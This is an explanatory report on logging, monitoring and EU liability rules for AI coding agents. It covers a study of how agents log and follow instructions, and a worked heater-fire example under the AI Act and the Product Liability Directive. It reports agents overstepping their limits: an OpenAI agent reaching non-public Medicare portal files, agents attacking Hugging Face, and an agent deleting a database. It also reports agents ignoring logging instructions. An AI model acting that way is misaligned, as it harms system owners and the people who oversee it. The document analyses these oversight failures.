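When agents did change logging, they made about 30% more logging changes per 1,000 lines than people, in repositories where both had changed it. Most of this gap arose because agents' code changes were usually smaller. In code changes of more than 2,500 lines, the rates were nearly identical.

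The content of the log messages may matter more than their number. Agents matched people's habits for logging errors well, but they were less likely to log routine information, such as confirmation that an operation had finished, or to log inside loops. A refund that the service refuses on purpose is not a program error, so the refusal could easily go unlogged.

Telling agents to add logs didn't work reliably. Ouatiti and colleagues found a linked issue or a file of standing instructions for 1,308 pull requests, but only 61 of these (4.7%) had any instruction about logging. The paper's headline finding is that agents failed to comply with such requests 67% of the time. That matches the result for the 15 pull requests whose instruction came from an issue, where agents complied in five. A sample this small gives only a rough idea of the true rate.

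Agents complied even less often with standing instructions to add logs, doing so in three of 36 cases, although some may never have received the file containing the instructions. In another ten cases, all from one project, the instruction was to remove temporary debugging messages. The agents complied every time, but they may never have added any such messages.

Ouatiti and colleagues call developers "silent janitors" because people made 72.5% of the later changes to agents' logging statements. But people made 99.5% of such changes in human-written pull requests, which needed revision slightly more often than agents' pull requests (82% against 77%). Agents haven't removed this work, but these figures aren't evidence that they have added to it.

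The models in the study include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current agents may follow instructions better. The researchers recommend automatic checks that block code without the required logs. For the refund service, such a check could require a log message whenever the code rejects a request. The team would also need an alert for when rejections rise, because the messages only help guests if someone reads them.

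### The Medicare portal and the late discovery

OpenAI's agents left records that the company didn't act on for about two months. On 18 June 2026, one of its agents gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, the agent was in an internal test and was looking for information about public spending on medicines. The files included aggregate statistics and internal file names that weren't public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

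OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August, during a review of past activity that it started only after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. The agent's actions had therefore left enough evidence for a reviewer to find them. If someone had looked in June, OpenAI could have warned Australia before the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI was also slow to give warning after it found the evidence. It notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access and nearly four weeks after the discovery. It attributed this second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on reporting by the Guardian, reports that OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation first and later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

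The notice went to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Bot Mutiny gives these dates for what followed:

| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | Someone at the agency reads the email | 85 |
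| 15 September | The agency tells Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency | 89 |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |

The longest delay came before OpenAI noticed the access, but the agency then took 12 days to ask its first question. Australia's own monitoring also missed the access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A task force is also considering whether anyone broke the law.

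A company that runs thousands of agents can't have people read every session, so software has to pick out the ones that matter. Simple totals can't identify them. GitLab's dashboard shows the number of agents, sessions and tool calls over the past seven or 30 days, which can reveal a sudden increase in use. But deleting Lemkin's database may have taken only a few calls, which would barely have changed the total.

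Alerts on particular actions would be more useful, for example when an agent deletes live data or reaches an outside system that its task doesn't require. GitLab can send its records to security software that raises such alerts, but the team has to write the rules and give someone the job of responding. That person also needs to know whom to call, and by when, if the affected system belongs to someone else.

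## European rules on logging, oversight and liability

Good records let a team explain what its agent did. Between them, three European Union (EU) laws cover whether the team has to keep those records, whom it has to warn and who pays for any harm.

Suppose a company sells a smart heater that customers control from their phones, and first puts it on the EU market in January 2027. Some heaters crash when the temperature sensor sends no reading, so a developer asks a coding agent to stop the crashes. The agent's update treats a missing reading as zero degrees. The crashes stop and the tests pass, but a heater with a broken sensor now runs constantly because its software treats the room as freezing. One of these heaters starts a fire in a customer's flat and burns her hand.

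| | AI Act | Product Liability Directive | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | High-risk AI systems | Harm from defective products, including software | Security of products that connect to a device or network |
| Who must keep evidence | Providers and users of high-risk systems keep logs | No general duty in advance, but a court can order disclosure | The manufacturer keeps technical documentation |
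| Who must oversee | People whom the system's user assigns | Nobody | The manufacturer handles vulnerabilities |
| Who pays the customer | Not covered | The manufacturer, and sometimes others | Not covered |
| Start | December 2027 or August 2028 | Products new to the market from 9 December 2026 | Reporting in September 2026, most other duties in December 2027 |

### The AI Act applies to the finished system

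*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks, notice substantial changes and monitor the system after its sale. The article lists specific contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. Those logs must include the times of each use and the people who verified the results.

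Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it while it runs. They must be able to understand its limits, reject its output and stop it.

The act generally classifies an AI system as high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, or is a safety component of certain products under the safety laws in Annex I. Writing software isn't a listed use, so the agent that changed the heater isn't high-risk just because it writes code. The heater isn't an AI system, since its thermostat follows ordinary programmed rules.

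Now suppose the company also sells an AI system that handles emergency shutdowns in a city's heating network, a use that Annex III covers. Article 12 would require the system to log its operation, such as when and why it cut the supply, but wouldn't require a record of the session in which an agent wrote part of the system's code. Article 14 would require that someone be able to override a shutdown, but not that anyone read the agent's patches. Other articles require technical documentation and quality management, so the company would still have to keep some record of development.

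*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls won't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. Many failures come from unclear roles, delegation or poor oversight, which those logs can miss. The approvals at Bashi AI show how logs can miss these problems, although the company's merges weren't a high-risk use.

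Lawmakers postponed Articles 12 and 14 until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, so no court has applied either article.

### Who pays for the fire

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces rules from 1985. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

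Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. In the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the directive's recitals (introductory paragraphs that explain its aims) exclude "the mere source code of software". The program running in the heater is therefore a product, but the source code the agent wrote isn't one by itself.

The heater company is the manufacturer whether an employee, a contractor or an agent wrote the update. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market, but the company can't use that defence here because the defect came from an update it controlled. A label warning that AI wrote the code wouldn't make the heater safe.

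The company could also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew. Engineers have long known that sensors fail, so this defence wouldn't succeed just because nobody at the company had read the agent's code.

The directive covers only some kinds of damage. The amounts below are made up.

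| The customer's loss | Amount | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical treatment and lost wages | €6,000 | Yes |
| Furniture | €4,000 | Yes |
| Laptop for both work and private use | €1,200 | Yes |
| Recovering family photos that had no backup | €700 | Yes |
| The heater | €250 | No, it is the defective product |
| Camera for work only | €2,000 | No |
| Recovering clients' files | €900 | No |

She can recover €11,900 of her €15,050 in losses, plus compensation for pain if national law allows it. According to the recitals, any professional use of data rules out compensation for them, so family photos that she also used in her business wouldn't count. This rule is easy to misread, and *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), a guide by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, describes data as covered unless people use them exclusively for work.

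The guests who never got their refunds would have no claim under this directive, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. They would have to rely on other law, such as their contract with the shop. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) explains that liability for AI otherwise remains largely a matter for national law.

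### What missing records could cost the company

The customer can't see the company's code or tests. Once she has enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a fire investigator's report, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The company may also have to compile information it already holds into a new document, such as a timeline of the update.

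Under Germany's draft law, disclosure may include design records, testing materials and monitoring data, according to Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act*. If an agent wrote the update, its session record would be an obvious request.

The court must presume that the heater was defective if any of these is true:

- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required.
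- The customer shows that the heater breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. This includes lacking logs that the law requires, so a breach of Article 12 could count against the maker of the city's shutdown system.
- The customer shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

If the heater is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. If proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, the customer need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. One example in the recitals is having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The heater runs ordinary code that an expert can read, so a court might not find proof excessively difficult just because an agent wrote the code.

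The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but it needs evidence. Suppose it believes old wiring caused the fire. If its records show that this heater never received the update and that the previous version shut down safely in tests, it has a good defence. If it kept neither record, it may fail to rebut the presumption and have to pay the €11,900. At that amount, 200 similar claims would cost it almost €2.4 million.

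Good records can also hurt the company. Proof of careful review is no defence when liability doesn't depend on fault, and a session record in which the agent noted its assumption about missing readings could help the customer win.

If the company had deleted the agent's prompts after 90 days for privacy reasons, it could argue that it had nothing left to disclose. A court might accept this, or might find that the deletion made it excessively difficult for the customer to prove her claim. No court has ruled on this. The customer can sue within three years of when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Her right to compensation normally expires ten years after the heater went on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. Ninety days therefore looks too short for keeping the records of a safety-related update. Matheson's *The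 New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) advises medical manufacturers to check that they preserve evidence about safety and decisions, and this company would do well to check the same.

### An uneven start in December 2026

The directive originally applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the old rules covered products from before that date. Neither covered a product that first went on sale on 9 December itself. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December".

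An update could also bring an older heater under the new rules, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. The recitals suggest that the update would have to be a substantial modification, such as one that changes the product's function or risks. It isn't clear whether a small bug fix that accidentally creates a fire hazard would qualify.

The directive also needs national laws to put it into effect. Eversheds Sutherland reported in November that only Hungary and Croatia had finished, 12 countries had started and 13 had made no significant progress. Its count may date from October, since the report describes the deadline as two months away. Matheson reported that Ireland hadn't published a draft law as of 4 December, although the government said it would meet the deadline.

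If the customer lives in a country that misses the deadline, she generally can't invoke the directive itself against a private company. National versions may also differ. For example, Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test for difficulty, which should make the test easier for claimants to meet.

### Security duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers the heater and its phone app because they connect to a network. It doesn't cover software that people use only through a browser, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*. The Act exempts medical devices, vehicles and aviation products, among other things.

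Most of the act applies from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then have to meet these requirements only if someone substantially modifies them, as Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* explains. For a product it launches in 2028, the company will have three main kinds of duty:

- **Documentation.** It must assess the cybersecurity risks under intended and foreseeable use, keep the assessment up to date and include it in the technical documentation. It must keep that documentation for at least ten years, or for the support period if that is longer.
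- **Components.** It must take care that other people's components, including free open-source ones, don't make the product insecure. If it finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has developed.
- **Support.** It must deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

The company therefore has to check any open-source package that an agent adds to the product's code. Code that the agent writes itself probably counts as the company's own work, not a third-party component, but no court has decided this. Either way, the company must make the whole product secure. The articles on these duties don't specifically require the company to keep the agent's prompts or session records, so the technical documentation could be complete and still leave out the agent's assumption about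 the sensor.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security, including for products already on sale. The assumption about missing readings is a safety fault and probably not a reportable security problem, though other product safety rules may require the company to report the fire.

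Suppose the same update also left a command unprotected, and attackers are using it to switch on heaters. The reporting deadlines run from when the company is reasonably certain of this after an initial assessment, according to Commission guidance cited in Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*. If that happens at 9 a.m. on a Monday, the company must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. Its final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification.

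The company submits these reports through a single website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a company may have to file again if it selects the wrong national response team. The company also has to inform affected users.

OpenAI took far longer than 24 hours to tell Australia about the access to the Medicare portal. But the act covers flaws in a manufacturer's own products, and its 24-hour deadline for a warning wouldn't have started until OpenAI noticed the access. The deadline may not start for the heater company either if nobody there reads its alerts.

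### When the code's author matters

The heater company has the same duties whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Who wrote it matters mainly when someone else might share the cost.

If another business had sold the company a faulty thermostat program, the customer could claim from both. It is less clear whether the customer could claim from the coding agent's provider. The Product Liability Directive treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, but the agent isn't a component of the heater. The component is the code the agent wrote, which the heater company requested, tested and shipped. The customer could argue that the agent was itself a defective product that caused the fire, but no court has ruled on such a claim under the new directive.

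After paying the customer, the heater company could try to recover money from any other liable business. No contract can reduce the customer's rights under the directive, but contracts can affect how businesses divide the cost. Terms like Cursor's, which hold the user responsible for evaluating suggestions, could make it harder for the heater company to recover anything from the agent's provider.

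Volunteers who write free software outside any commercial activity aren't liable under the directive. If the agent had added a volunteer's faulty library to the heater, the heater company would have to pay. The exemption also protects an unpaid Linux contributor, so accepting the "full responsibility" that the kernel project asks for doesn't make that person liable as a manufacturer.

If a reseller has an agent substantially change the heater's software without the company's consent and then sells the heater, the directive treats the reseller as its manufacturer, so the reseller could be liable for a defect. The reseller can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part the change didn't affect, which would be hard without a record of what the agent changed.
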